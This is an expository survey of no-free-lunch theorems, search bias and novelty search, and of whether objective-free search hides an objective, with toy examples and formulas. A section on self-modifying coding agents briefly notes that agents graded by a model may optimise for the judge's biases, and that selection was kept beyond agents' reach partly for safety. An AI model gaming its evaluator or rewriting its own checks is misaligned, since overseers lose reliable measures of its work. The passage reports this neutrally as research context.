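# No-free-lunch theorems, inductive bias and whether a search can have no objective

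## What it means to search without an objective

In computer science, a search is a procedure that tries candidates from a large set of possibilities and uses the results to choose what to try next. Engineers use searches to design robot controllers, fit statistical models and, more recently, improve the code of AI agents. Nearly all of these searches have an objective, which is a quantity they try to increase or decrease. Since 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have argued that a search can work without an objective, and that on some hard problems it works better without one. Critics reply that every search favours some outcomes over others, so it still has an objective, only a less visible one. Part of the argument depends on the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s which show that all search algorithms perform equally when averaged over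 a suitably symmetric set of problems.

### Candidates, scores and targets

The search space is the set of all candidates that a search could examine. An objective function gives each candidate a score, which the search tries to raise or lower. A target is the set of candidates that count as success, whether or not the search has any information about it. A search can have a target without an objective function. In a lottery, for example, the winning tickets are the target, but a buyer has no score that ranks one losing ticket as closer to winning than another. People often confuse the two because in ordinary engineering the score measures progress towards success.

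In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) build this separation into their definitions. They define a search problem as a finite search space Ω, a target T inside it, and an "information resource" F, which is the outside data used to start the search and evaluate candidates. An objective function is one kind of information resource. The search algorithm is the rule that takes the history so far (the candidates tried, and what F returned for each) and produces the probabilities for the next pick. The definitions don't require F to contain any information about T.

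The crudest algorithm ignores the history altogether. Uniform sampling draws every candidate with equal probability, and it is the usual yardstick for everything else. *No Free Lunch Theorems* uses a variant that never visits the same point twice. Search bias is a departure from the yardstick: a difference between the outcomes a search tends to produce and a stated reference distribution, usually uniform sampling. Montañez and colleagues measure it against one target at a time:

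Bias(D, T) = E[q(T, F)] − k/|Ω|

Here q(T, F) is the chance that a single pick lands in the target, averaged over the picks in a run. E is the expectation over information resources F drawn from a distribution D, and k is the number of candidates in the target. With 1,000 candidates, 10 of them in the target, uniform sampling succeeds on 1% of picks. An algorithm that averages 4% has a bias of +0.03 towards that target. One that averages 0.2% has a bias of −0.008, so it tends to avoid the target. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since anyone who wants to find something wants a bias towards it.

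A search can only be uniform over a particular list of candidates, and the choice of list matters. In a search for a program that steers a robot, thousands of different programs may drive the robot into the same wall, so sampling uniformly over program texts can be heavily biased over the places where the robot ends up.

In machine learning, the related term "inductive bias" means whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. For example, a program might draw a straight line through five points even though infinitely many curves also pass through them.

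### How an objective can mislead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, base much of their case on a maze. A small artificial neural network steers a simulated robot through it, using six rangefinders that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four radar sensors that give the rough direction of the goal. The candidates in the search are networks rather than paths, and the target is the set of networks that drive the robot to the goal within a fixed time. The obvious objective function is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out.

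The maze has dead ends that run towards the goal and stop just short of it. Suppose one network drives straight into a dead end and finishes 3 metres from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Another turns away, follows a corridor that eventually leads round to the goal, and runs out of time 25 metres away. The objective function scores the first network much higher, so an evolutionary algorithm, which copies high scorers with small random changes and drops the rest, will copy that one. Most of its offspring also finish in the dead end, and those that back out score worse and are dropped. After some generations the whole population finishes in the dead end, and no small change raises any score.

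Researchers call this deception. In David Goldberg's original 1987 definition, a problem was deceptive if combining small genetic building blocks did not lead to the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, use the word more loosely, for any problem in which following the objective function leads to local optima, which are candidates that score better than all their near neighbours but still fall short of the goal. They blame the objective function rather than the algorithm, and they expect the problem to be worse for more ambitious objectives, because the precursors of a remote goal rarely resemble it. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart achieves nothing and the way out is to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. The standard remedies keep the misleading objective function. Some protect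 diversity in the population. Others train on a graded series of easier tasks, which helps only if somebody already knows the intermediate steps.

The blame is fair for this particular score. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which reuses the set-up, notes that straight-line distance ignores walls. A score that measured the remaining walk along the corridors would deceive much less, if at all. But writing that score requires already knowing the way through the maze, and nobody knows the way to the solution of an ambitious problem. Deception is therefore evidence against the objectives that people are able to write down, which is a weaker conclusion than one against objectives in general.

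### Novelty search, step by step

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, keeps the evolutionary algorithm but changes how it scores candidates. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones, whether or not the candidate gets closer to the goal.

The experimenter first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the set of measurements used to compare how candidates behave. In the maze, the simplest descriptor is the robot's final position, which is two numbers. A richer one lists the robot's positions at intervals along the way. Either way, each candidate becomes a point in a behaviour space, and the distance between two points represents how differently the candidates behave.

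In every generation the program runs each candidate, records its descriptor, and looks up the k nearest points among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. The mean distance to those points is the candidate's sparseness score:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where x is the candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. Experimenters settle k by trial, and the maze work used 15. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive for good. The highest scorers then reproduce, with mutations, and the cycle starts again.

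With k set to 3 for simplicity, the first robot to finish in the pocket behind the wall scores high because no other robot has stopped nearby. Once the archive has filled with endings there, a newcomer whose nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 2 metres away scores about 1.3. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 9, 10 and 14 metres from its nearest neighbours, scores 11. Selection now favours the corridor, even though it is farther from the goal. Without the archive, the population could return to places it had left and score highly there again.

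The goal never influences which candidates reproduce. The program checks whether each robot has reached it, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can be expected to find something even in a vast space because a great many networks produce the same behaviour. The algorithm can keep adding nodes to a network indefinitely, but a robot in a walled maze can stop in only a limited number of distinguishable spots. They also pair novelty search with NEAT, a method that evolves small networks first and enlarges them gradually, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. Critics can point out that neither advantage comes from the novelty score itself.

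### The hidden-objective critique

Lehman and Stanley describe their method as having "no explicit objective", but they also write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". The hidden-objective critique starts from the apparent tension between those phrases. On this view, a procedure that scores candidates and breeds from the top scorers has an objective, and the remaining question is where its designers have put it.

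Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) argue in *Agent Spaces* that because a practitioner chooses the behaviour descriptor, the exploration, the diversity it achieves and the final reward all depend on what that practitioner believes. Lehman and Stanley themselves advise that the novelty measure "must be fitted to the domain". Raisbeck and colleagues object that anyone who follows this advice can hardly separate the algorithm from the problem or from the person applying it. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) likewise describes designers tailoring descriptors by hand, using prior knowledge of the system and the task. The objection is strong in the maze, where success means reaching a place and the descriptor records a place. If the experimenter had described robots by how many left turns they made, novelty search would have collected new turn counts and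 might never have crossed the maze.

The domain may also guide the search, as an objective would. Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to stay manageable because a task's constraints, such as walls and physics, limit which behaviours are possible, and a critic would count those limits as guidance.

Newer systems raise the issue in another form because they use a large pretrained model to judge novelty. They are a kind of open-ended search, which should keep producing new and interesting results without a fixed end point. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) lists several rival definitions, including one that describes exploration "without explicit end goals". It adopts the definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which calls a system open-ended if its products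 are both novel and learnable for an observer. Whether a system is open-ended then depends on the observer, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, but it can be measured once the observer is specified. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that the field still lacks a coherent definition, and that novelty and learnability together do not show that an agent is getting better at anything.

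When a model judges what counts as new, the search's hidden objective is fairly easy to see. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search for simulated worlds that keep producing new images, with newness measured by a vision-language model. The paper says this "outsources the subjectivity" to the model's way of representing images. It defines the search as finding the settings that minimise the average similarity between each image and its closest predecessor, which is an objective function by any ordinary definition. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that agents graded by a model may end up optimising for the judge's latent biases.

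In *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, Hertzmann (2022) finds it hard to write down open-ended search as an algorithm distinct from optimisation. He argues that novelty search applied to path planning is essentially a variant of a well-known goal-directed planner from 1998. He also thinks that creative people do have objectives, though very high-level ones. Stanley and Lehman had cited Elvis Presley, whose signature sound came out of playing around in the studio, as an example of discovery without an objective. Hertzmann answers that Presley and his band had the objective of recording a good song.

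Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an objective. Lehman and Stanley define non-objective search as search without a *final explicit* objective, and they answer the critique by saying that novelty favours no particular part of the search space. Showing that novelty search raises a score does not show that it pursues a fixed end. Hertzmann's version has the opposite weakness, because "record a good song" is so broad a goal that it rules out very little, and the band could not have used it to choose which take to keep.

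### Agents that rewrite their own code

The dispute matters in practice because AI agents now edit their own programs, and the people who build them describe them as open-ended. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents that modify themselves, and gives benchmark scores heavy weight in choosing parents. In later systems, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls "fully open-ended systems", the agents can also edit the procedure that generates the edits. The agents write in Python, which can express any computable procedure, so the search space imposes hardly any limit. If the critique is right, the limit lies in the rule that decides which agents reproduce.

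The builders concede much of this. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe one of the systems labelled "fully open-ended" and state that their agents "cannot alter the outer process" that selects and evaluates them. The distribution of tasks is also fixed. They kept these parts fixed partly for safety, and have let agents change the selection of parents only in preliminary trials. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers suggest evolving the tasks alongside the agents, so that self-improvement is no longer "tied to a single objective". *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes how a fixed benchmark can limit the search, because agents that have mastered it keep changing their code but return to the same narrow set of solutions.

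Letting agents rewrite their own evaluation may not remove the objective either. *Hyperagents* opens with a regress. If a fixed higher-level program improves the agent, that program limits how the agent can improve, and adding another program above it only moves the limit up a level. The paper proposes to avoid this with an agent that can edit its own improver. A critic can apply the same regress to evaluation, since an agent that rewrites its own tests still needs some basis for choosing which rewrites to keep. If that basis stays fixed, it limits what the agents can become, but it also gives outsiders something definite to inspect when they have to predict where the system will go.

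### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about hidden objectives tend to slide between these statements:

- No search can be free of bias.
- No search can be free of an objective.
- No useful search can be free of either.

A search is biased if its outcomes depart from a reference distribution. Even uniform sampling is uniform only over a particular list of candidates, so it can be biased relative to a different list. A search has an objective if something in the procedure scores candidates and acts to change the score. On the face of it, bias does not imply an objective. A loaded die can come up six more often than a fair one, though nothing inside it scores the faces. Anyone who argues from "every search has a bias" to "every search has an objective" must therefore also defend the premise that a bias and an objective are the same thing.

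The claim about usefulness is more modest and harder to rebut. Someone who makes it can grant that uniform sampling has neither a bias nor an objective, and add that it is hopeless in a large space. In their title, Montañez and colleagues call bias-free search *futile*, not impossible. Their argument concerns only bias, so even if it succeeds completely, it leaves open whether a useful search needs an objective.

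Each claim therefore needs its own test. The no-free-lunch theorems come first because they show what a search algorithm can achieve when all kinds of problems are equally likely.

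## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known of these theorems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It states that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided they use no information about a problem except the scores of the candidates they have already tried. A method that keeps moving to higher-scoring neighbours therefore finds high scores no faster, on that average, than one that keeps moving to lower-scoring neighbours. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, found that misreadings of the result are common in the research literature, so its conditions need careful reading.

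### The 1997 theorem and its conditions

Write X for the search space and Y for the set of possible scores. An objective function f gives each candidate in X one score from Y. With 10 candidates and 2 possible scores there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such functions, and the theorem averages over all of them with equal weight. A search algorithm a is a rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and picks one it has not yet tried. After m picks it has produced a list d of m scores. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

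Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every f, and P is the probability that the algorithm produces exactly the list d on f. If the algorithm makes no random choices, P is 0 or 1, so each side counts the functions that lead to d. This count is the same for every algorithm, so any measure of performance that depends only on the list, such as the best score found or the number of picks before the first success, has the same average over all f. The result also holds for algorithms that pick at random.

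X and Y must be finite, which they are for anything that runs on a digital computer. Only distinct candidates count. Many practical methods retry candidates, which can put them below the average that all methods otherwise share. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, point out that keeping a database of past evaluations is enough to prevent these repeats.

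The condition that matters most for novelty search is that the algorithm learns nothing about a candidate except its score. Researchers call this black-box search. Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* illustrates it with a film scene in which a blind man on a park bench twists a Rubik's cube at random, holds it up to his friend and asks whether it is solved. Methods that use the slope of the objective function are not black-box, and neither is branch and bound, which rules out groups of candidates by evaluating partial solutions. The theorem also doesn't cover computing time, since an algorithm that takes a week to choose each candidate can produce the same list of scores as one that takes a second.

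### Three candidates, eight functions

A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose there are three candidates, called left, middle and right, and each can score 0 or 1. There are then eight possible objective functions, each written as its three scores in order, so 011 gives left a 0 and the other two a 1. The aim is to find a 1 within two picks. The table compares two fixed search orders and marks the functions whose scores never fall from left to right.

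| Function | Left, then middle | Right, then middle | Scores never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | fails | fails | yes |
| 001 | fails | succeeds | yes |
| 010 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 011 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |
| 100 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 101 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 110 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 111 | succeeds | succeeds | yes |

Each order succeeds on six of the eight functions, and so does every other algorithm. Four of the eight functions give a 1 to whichever candidate the algorithm picks first. The other four give that candidate a 0 and contain every combination of scores for the two untried candidates. Two of those four give a 1 to whichever candidate the algorithm picks next, which brings the total to six. This argument covers all twelve possible algorithms. There are twelve because the first pick can be any of three candidates and the second can depend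 on the first score.

Wolpert and Macready's general proof repeats this step by induction. However many candidates an algorithm has tried, the functions that fit the scores so far divide equally among the possible scores of any untried candidate, so past scores don't help predict future ones.

Culberson reaches the same conclusion by imagining an adversary inside the black box who makes up the function on demand. When the algorithm evaluates a new candidate, the adversary draws a score at random and records it, so that evaluating the candidate again returns the same score. The scores are indistinguishable from those of a function drawn at random in advance. Since the draw does not depend on which candidate the algorithm evaluates, no method of choosing candidates can help. Culberson also shows that the average performance, which is the same for all algorithms, is poor. If the candidates are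 strings of 30 binary digits, each with a different score, a million evaluations will find the best string on about 0.09% of the possible functions, whatever the algorithm.

The same result holds in a slightly larger case. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, listed all 16 functions that assign a score of 0 or 1 to each of four candidates, and searched each function in all 24 fixed orders, which do not depend on the scores. Every order needed 30 evaluations in total to reach the minimum of all the functions.

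The no-repeat condition matters even in an example this small. A search that draws its two picks uniformly from all three candidates, and so may draw the same one twice, averages five and a third successes out of eight instead of six.

Algorithms with equal averages can also differ greatly on a single problem. For example, the right-hand candidate is the best possible first pick for 001 but a wasted one for 100. Wolpert and Macready construct two algorithms where the first beats the second by a wide margin on one function, and the second never beats the first by as much on any function. The second makes up the difference by beating the first by smaller margins on more functions.

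### When the averages come apart

Four of the functions have scores that never fall from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. If we keep only these, a search that starts at the right-hand end succeeds within two picks on three of the four, while one that picks left and then middle succeeds on only two. The searches no longer tie because every remaining function that contains a 1 has a 1 at the right-hand end.

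The full set of objective functions was closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any function's scores among the candidates gives a function that is also in the set. The remaining set is not, because it contains 001 but not 010 or 100. Under the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, which Igel and Toussaint set out in their review, all algorithms tie on every measure of performance over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

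The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Suppose three cards, one of them an ace, are shuffled and laid face down. Turning over any two finds the ace two times in three. The possible arrangements correspond to the functions 001, 010 and 100, where 1 marks the ace. These are only three of the eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to three candidates, but the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values of any function in it gives another function in it. All algorithms therefore perform equally well on average over the set. The eight functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and any set made up of whole groups is closed under permutation.

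The "only if" half of the theorem guarantees only that, when a set is not closed, some two algorithms differ on some measure of performance. These need not be the algorithms or the measure that anyone cares about. For example, the set containing only 000 and 011 is not closed, yet every algorithm finds a 1 within two picks on 011 and fails on 000, so all of them tie on that measure. They differ only on the first pick, where the left-hand candidate is 0 in both functions and the other two are 1 in 011. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (Müller, 2025) shows that free lunches exist for functions that are sums of terms that each depend on two variables. A result of that kind establishes that a better algorithm exists for the class, but finding it is a separate task.

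Igel and Toussaint drop the assumption that all functions in the set are equally likely. In their non-uniform version, all algorithms tie if and only if functions with the same scores in a different arrangement have the same probability. Each group of such rearrangements can have any total probability. Suppose 000 has probability 0.5, each function with a single 1 has 0.1, each function with two 1s has 0.05, and 111 has 0.05. Every algorithm then finds a 1 within two picks 40% of the time. If 001 instead has probability 0.2 and 100 has none, picking right then middle succeeds 50% of the time and left then middle 30%, even though the probability of each number of 1s is unchanged.

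Their proof of the "only if" half uses two algorithms that each test the candidates in a fixed order. Let f and g contain the same scores in different arrangements, and let f be more probable than g. The second algorithm's order is chosen so that it produces the same sequence of scores on g as the first produces on f. If performance means producing that sequence, the first algorithm succeeds with the probability of f and the second with the smaller probability of g. Neither algorithm reacts to the scores, so the first does better only because of its order.

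### Performance as alignment

The same calculation gives a general formula for how well an algorithm will do. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats it as more fundamental than the tie itself. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the problem at hand, and let D(f) be the probability that the algorithm reaches a given level of performance on f after m picks. The probability that it reaches that level on the problem it actually meets is

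Σ P(f) × D(f)

with the sum again running over every f. In mathematics this is an inner product: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The list of D(f) values describes the algorithm and contains nothing about the world, while the list of P(f) values describes the world and contains nothing about the algorithm. The total is large when the algorithm does well on the functions that are probable. Wolpert calls this being "aligned" with the distribution of problems.

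In the toy case, with the functions in the table's order, left then middle has the list (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and right then middle has (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). If all eight functions have probability 1/8, both totals are 6/8. If the four functions that never fall have probability 1/4 each and the others have probability 0, the totals are 2/4 for left then middle and 3/4 for right then middle, as before.

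Wolpert and Macready give the formula a geometric reading. Each list is an arrow in a space with one dimension for every function. The uniform distribution points along the diagonal, and by the theorem every algorithm's arrow has the same projection onto that diagonal. In the toy case, every arrow contains six 1s and makes an angle of exactly 30 degrees with the diagonal. The arrows lie on a cone, and changing the algorithm moves the arrow around the cone but no closer to the diagonal. Tilting an arrow towards one set of problems therefore tilts it away from others. For example, the right-then-middle algorithm has one more success than its rival on the functions that never fall, and one fewer on the remaining four.

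Wolpert accepts that real-world problems are not all equally likely, and says the theorem should not be read as recommending a uniform distribution. But he argues that non-uniformity alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm. In the toy case, suppose an engineer knows that the scores run in one direction but does not know which. If they never fall from left to right, starting at the right is better. If they never rise, the possible score sets are 000, 100, 110 and 111, and left then middle wins by three to two. The engineer cannot use this structure to choose an algorithm without knowing which way the scores run. Wolpert proves a general version of this result, that all algorithms tie again when performance is averaged over all possible distributions P.

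An algorithm can be aligned with its problems by design or by accident. Wolpert's example of design is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. He presumes that thousands of person-years of work have produced algorithms aligned with the kinds of route-planning problem that interest researchers, although nobody has written down the distribution those problems come from. People also dispute whether the problems they meet in practice have enough structure to make the tie in average performance irrelevant, but that is a separate question because the formula holds for any distribution.

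### The same result for learning

A learning algorithm uses cases it has seen to predict cases it has not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as their example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If the learner has tasted six of the eight, there are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, exactly one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. If the four labellings are equally likely, its expected error is one half, the same as guessing at random.

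The six known bowls did not affect the result, because every labelling of the other two was equally compatible with them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that assuming a uniform distribution therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The result also applies only to unseen cases and depends on scoring each prediction as either right or wrong.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, states that performance above chance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of performance below chance in others. Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, gives the corollary that the difference between two learners' accuracy on unseen cases, summed over all possible label probabilities, is zero. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept the law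 but argue that summing performance this way matters only in a uniformly random universe.

In cross-validation, a researcher sets aside part of the data, tests several methods on it and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation is the same procedure, except that the researcher keeps the method with the most errors. Wolpert concludes that the two perform equally well when averaged over all possible target functions. Researchers still prefer cross-validation. According to Wolpert, this preference amounts to a belief about which functions are likely, and nobody has managed to express that belief mathematically.

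In both learning and search, a method beats chance only on some problems. The inductive bias determines which ones for a learner, and the order of the picks determines which ones for a search, whether or not that order responds to scores.

### A search that ignores the scores

The 1997 definition of an algorithm requires a rule for choosing the next candidate, but the rule can ignore every score. Reading candidates off a printed list qualifies. The theorem therefore covers searches with no objective, and averaged uniformly over all possible problems, they perform as well as methods that follow the score closely. This gives the hidden-objective critique less support than one might expect, because the theorem doesn't imply that a search needs an objective.

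The comparison still needs an objective function. Performance in the theorem is a number calculated from a list of scores, and a search that runs without scores produces no such list. To judge such a search, an observer has to choose a target set of candidates that count as successes, score those 1 and the rest 0, and count the picks the search makes before it reaches a 1.

If a target contains 10 of 1,000 candidates and every set of 10 is equally likely, the corresponding objective functions are closed under permutation, so every search that avoids repeats performs equally well on average. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of picks to the first success as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where |X| is the number of candidates and n is the number of successful ones. Here that is 1,001/11, or 91 picks. Going down a list in a fixed order therefore takes 91 picks on average, as does any evolutionary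 algorithm that never repeats a candidate.

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, that target was the goal of the maze. If novelty search reaches the goal in fewer runs than uniform sampling without repeats would need, the formula implies that novelty search is aligned with that target. The formula does not show whether the alignment comes from the descriptor, the mutations, the small networks the search starts from, or luck. The theorem cannot be used to judge an open-ended search that has no goal even in the observer's mind.

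Wolpert and Macready's theorems for fixed and changing objective functions do not directly cover novelty search when novelty itself is treated as the objective function. The algorithm selects for high novelty scores, but these depend on what the search has already found, whereas an objective function in the 1997 theorem gives each candidate one fixed score. Their second theorem allows the objective function to change during a search, but only in ways that do not depend on the candidates the algorithm picks. In novelty search, the algorithm's picks change the scores.

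### What behaviours can add

Novelty search also receives the behaviour of each candidate it has run, which the theorem's black box never returns. An algorithm that receives both a score and a behaviour is not a black-box algorithm in the 1997 sense, so it might seem exempt from the tie.

Whether a record of the behaviours seen so far helps a search find its target depends on how behaviours relate to the target. Suppose there are N candidates, each with a fixed behaviour, and every set of k candidates is equally likely to be the target, whatever the behaviours are. After j failures, each untried candidate is in the target with probability k/(N − j), regardless of the record. An algorithm that uses the record therefore has the same chance of success as one that ignores it. Using the record can improve that chance only if some behaviours make success more likely than others.

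Suppose there are six programs for a robot. Programs 1 and 2 drive it to one place, 3 and 4 to a second, and 5 and 6 to a third. A novelty-seeking search that can predict where each program leads tries program 1 and then program 3, while a search that works down the list tries 1 and then 2. If exactly one program succeeds and all six are equally likely to be the one, each search finds it within two tries with probability 1/3. Now suppose instead that both programs leading to one of the places succeed, and that the three places are equally likely. The novelty-seeking search then finds a successful program within two tries with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the search that works down the list and 3/5 for two different programs drawn at random. Avoiding places already visited now helps, because a failure at one place rules out the other program that leads there.

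The information can also favour the list. Suppose the winner is always program 1 or program 2, with equal probability, because success depends on some detail of steering that the descriptor does not record. Within two tries, the list then always finds the winner, while the novelty-seeking search finds it only half the time. An engineer who knew this would want a search that stayed near familiar behaviour.

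The example also helped the novelty-seeking search by letting it anticipate which programs behave alike. Real novelty search has to run a program before it can record the behaviour. It looks for new behaviours by making small changes to programs that have behaved unusually, which works if the changed programs tend to behave like the originals. Without that regularity, the 1997 theorem applies again, with behaviours in place of scores. If three programs can each end in place A or place B, there are eight ways to assign places to programs. Any algorithm that runs two different programs will have visited both places in exactly four of the eight. On average over all such assignments, novelty search therefore finds new behaviours no faster than running the programs in the order of a printed list.

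Novelty search can therefore beat chance at reaching a target only if the behaviours of tried programs help to predict those of untried ones, and if a program's behaviour is informative about its success. In the maze, the second condition is almost completely met when the behaviour descriptor is the robot's final position.

An informative descriptor is hard to choose without knowing the domain. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the description of behaviours the most challenging part of the method, and reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". The calculation would lead us to expect this, because where almost any behaviour is possible and few are related to the target, a search can keep finding new ones indefinitely without improving its chances. The paper's remedy is to combine novelty search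 and search towards an objective with guidance from a person, which adds information about the target that the novelty score lacks.

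## Whether structure in the world, or learning, removes the need for bias

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible objective functions. On a large search space, most of these are noise that nobody will want to optimize, because the score of one candidate is unrelated to the scores of similar ones. Many researchers therefore accept the theorem but ignore it. They argue that real problems have structure, and that one search that exploits this structure might do well on all of them. A more ambitious hope is that a search could start with no bias and learn one from experience.

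### Real problems are not shuffled

All algorithms perform equally well on average only if the set of problems is closed under permutation, so one reply is to show that real sets of problems are not. McDermott does this for the travelling salesman problem with six cities. In his example, the shortest round trip has length 6 and the longest has length 32. Swapping two neighbouring cities in the shortest trip gives six other trips, each of length 8.

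Exchanging the scores of the best and worst trips, and leaving every other score alone, gives a new set of scores. If the set of travelling salesman problems were closed under permutation, some table of distances would produce these scores. The trip that used to be best would have length 32, while its six near-copies would still have length 8. Each near-copy keeps four of the trip's six legs and replaces the other two with links between cities two stops apart. The total length of the six near-copies, 48, counts every original leg four times and every link twice, so 48 = 4 × 32 + 2S, where S is the total length of the links. S would have to be −40, which is impossible because distances can't be negative.

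The general reason is that a small change to a trip changes its length by a limited amount. McDermott uses "locality" for a looser version of this property, in which neighbouring candidates have more similar scores, on average, than candidates picked at random. Shuffling the scores destroys locality, so a set of functions that all have it is not closed under permutation. A search that makes small changes to good candidates directly exploits locality.

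McDermott concludes that an algorithm can do well in one application without doing worse in another. Vehicle-routing problems make up a tiny part of the set that results from shuffling their scores in every possible way, and he expects the same of other applications. A single algorithm could therefore beat random search on every problem people care about and do worse than random search only on the shuffled versions. He suggests that general-purpose methods such as genetic algorithms may already have become specialised in this way, because researchers kept and varied the methods that worked and dropped the rest. If so, these methods have a bias that nobody has written down.

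Wolpert and Macready wrote that structure justifies the choice of an algorithm only if the designer knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. McDermott answers that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. He is right about performance, but Wolpert and Macready were asking what reason anyone has to expect an algorithm to perform well. An engineer whose genetic algorithm has always worked may be unable to explain why it should work on the next problem.

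Two searches can also tie on a set that is not closed under permutation, and McDermott describes how this could happen with a realistic problem. Exchanging the scores of a well-behaved function's best and worst candidates, as in the six-city example, produces what he calls a trap. A search that always moves towards worse scores should do well on the trap, because the best candidate is now among the bad ones. A search that climbs and a search that descends perform equally well over the original function and the trap together.

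The choice of problems can also reverse a ranking. Sroka built new test sets by adding and subtracting the 16 functions on which all 24 search orders had tied. Some orders were consistently better than others on the new sets, although every function came from the original 16.

### Continuous spaces and self-play

The 1997 proof works by counting functions, so it requires a finite search space. In engineering, candidates are often real numbers, such as a length or a temperature. In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), Alabert, Caballero and colleagues study random functions that score every number between 0 and 1. They find two cases in which all algorithms tie. In the first, each point's score is drawn independently from the same distribution, so evaluating one point reveals nothing about any other. In the second, the function is flat.

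If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, almost every resulting function is unbounded in both directions, so it has no minimum to find. Alabert and colleagues require the random function to be measurable, which for bounded scores means that averages over intervals are well defined. They show that because independent fluctuations cancel out over every interval, however short, the score at almost every point cannot be random. If the scores also have finite variance, flat functions are the only remaining case in which all algorithms tie.

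The result corrects an earlier paper by Auger and Teytaud, who had found no ties in continuous spaces. McDermott notes that Rowe and colleagues reject the probabilistic framing and prove a result like the original one for infinite spaces. He leaves the dispute open, partly because the finite theorem covers any search that runs on a computer. Even if Alabert and colleagues have the better framing, their result shows only that some algorithms suit a given model of random functions better than others, and somebody still has to choose the model.

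In 2005, Wolpert and Macready found a more surprising exception in coevolution, where a candidate's score comes from contests with other candidates. In self-play, a common form of coevolution, a program improves by playing against versions of itself, and the search must eventually choose a champion. Wolpert counts this exception among the "free lunches", where one algorithm is better than another without any assumption about which problems are likely. McDermott's explanation is that a search wastes evaluations when it tests its champion only against very weak opponents, much as it does when it revisits old candidates.

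A small example shows how a free lunch can arise. Suppose there are three strategies, A, B and C, and two opponents. A search can play two matches before it names a champion, and it succeeds only if the champion beats both opponents. Each of the six possible matches is a win or a loss, so there are 64 possible tables of results, all treated as equally likely. One search always plays A against both opponents, then names A if it won twice and B otherwise. It succeeds on 28 of the 64 tables. A second search does the same unless A loses to the first opponent. In that case it plays B against the same opponent, then names B if B wins and C otherwise. It succeeds on 32 tables.

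The 1997 theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only performance that depends on the scores obtained during a search. Here, performance also depends on matches that were not played during the search. A strategy that has lost once can no longer succeed as champion, so giving it a second match is wasteful.

The second search does better on average over all possible tables, which the theorem rules out for ordinary search. Its advantage comes from how success is defined. If a champion had to beat only one opponent, there would be no reason to drop A after a single loss. A designer still needs information about the game to tell whether A, B or C is the strongest strategy.

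### Simple data and simple models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose that the structure real problems have in common is the low Kolmogorov complexity of their data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Such strings are extremely rare, since fewer than one in a million random strings have a program even 21 bits shorter than the string itself.

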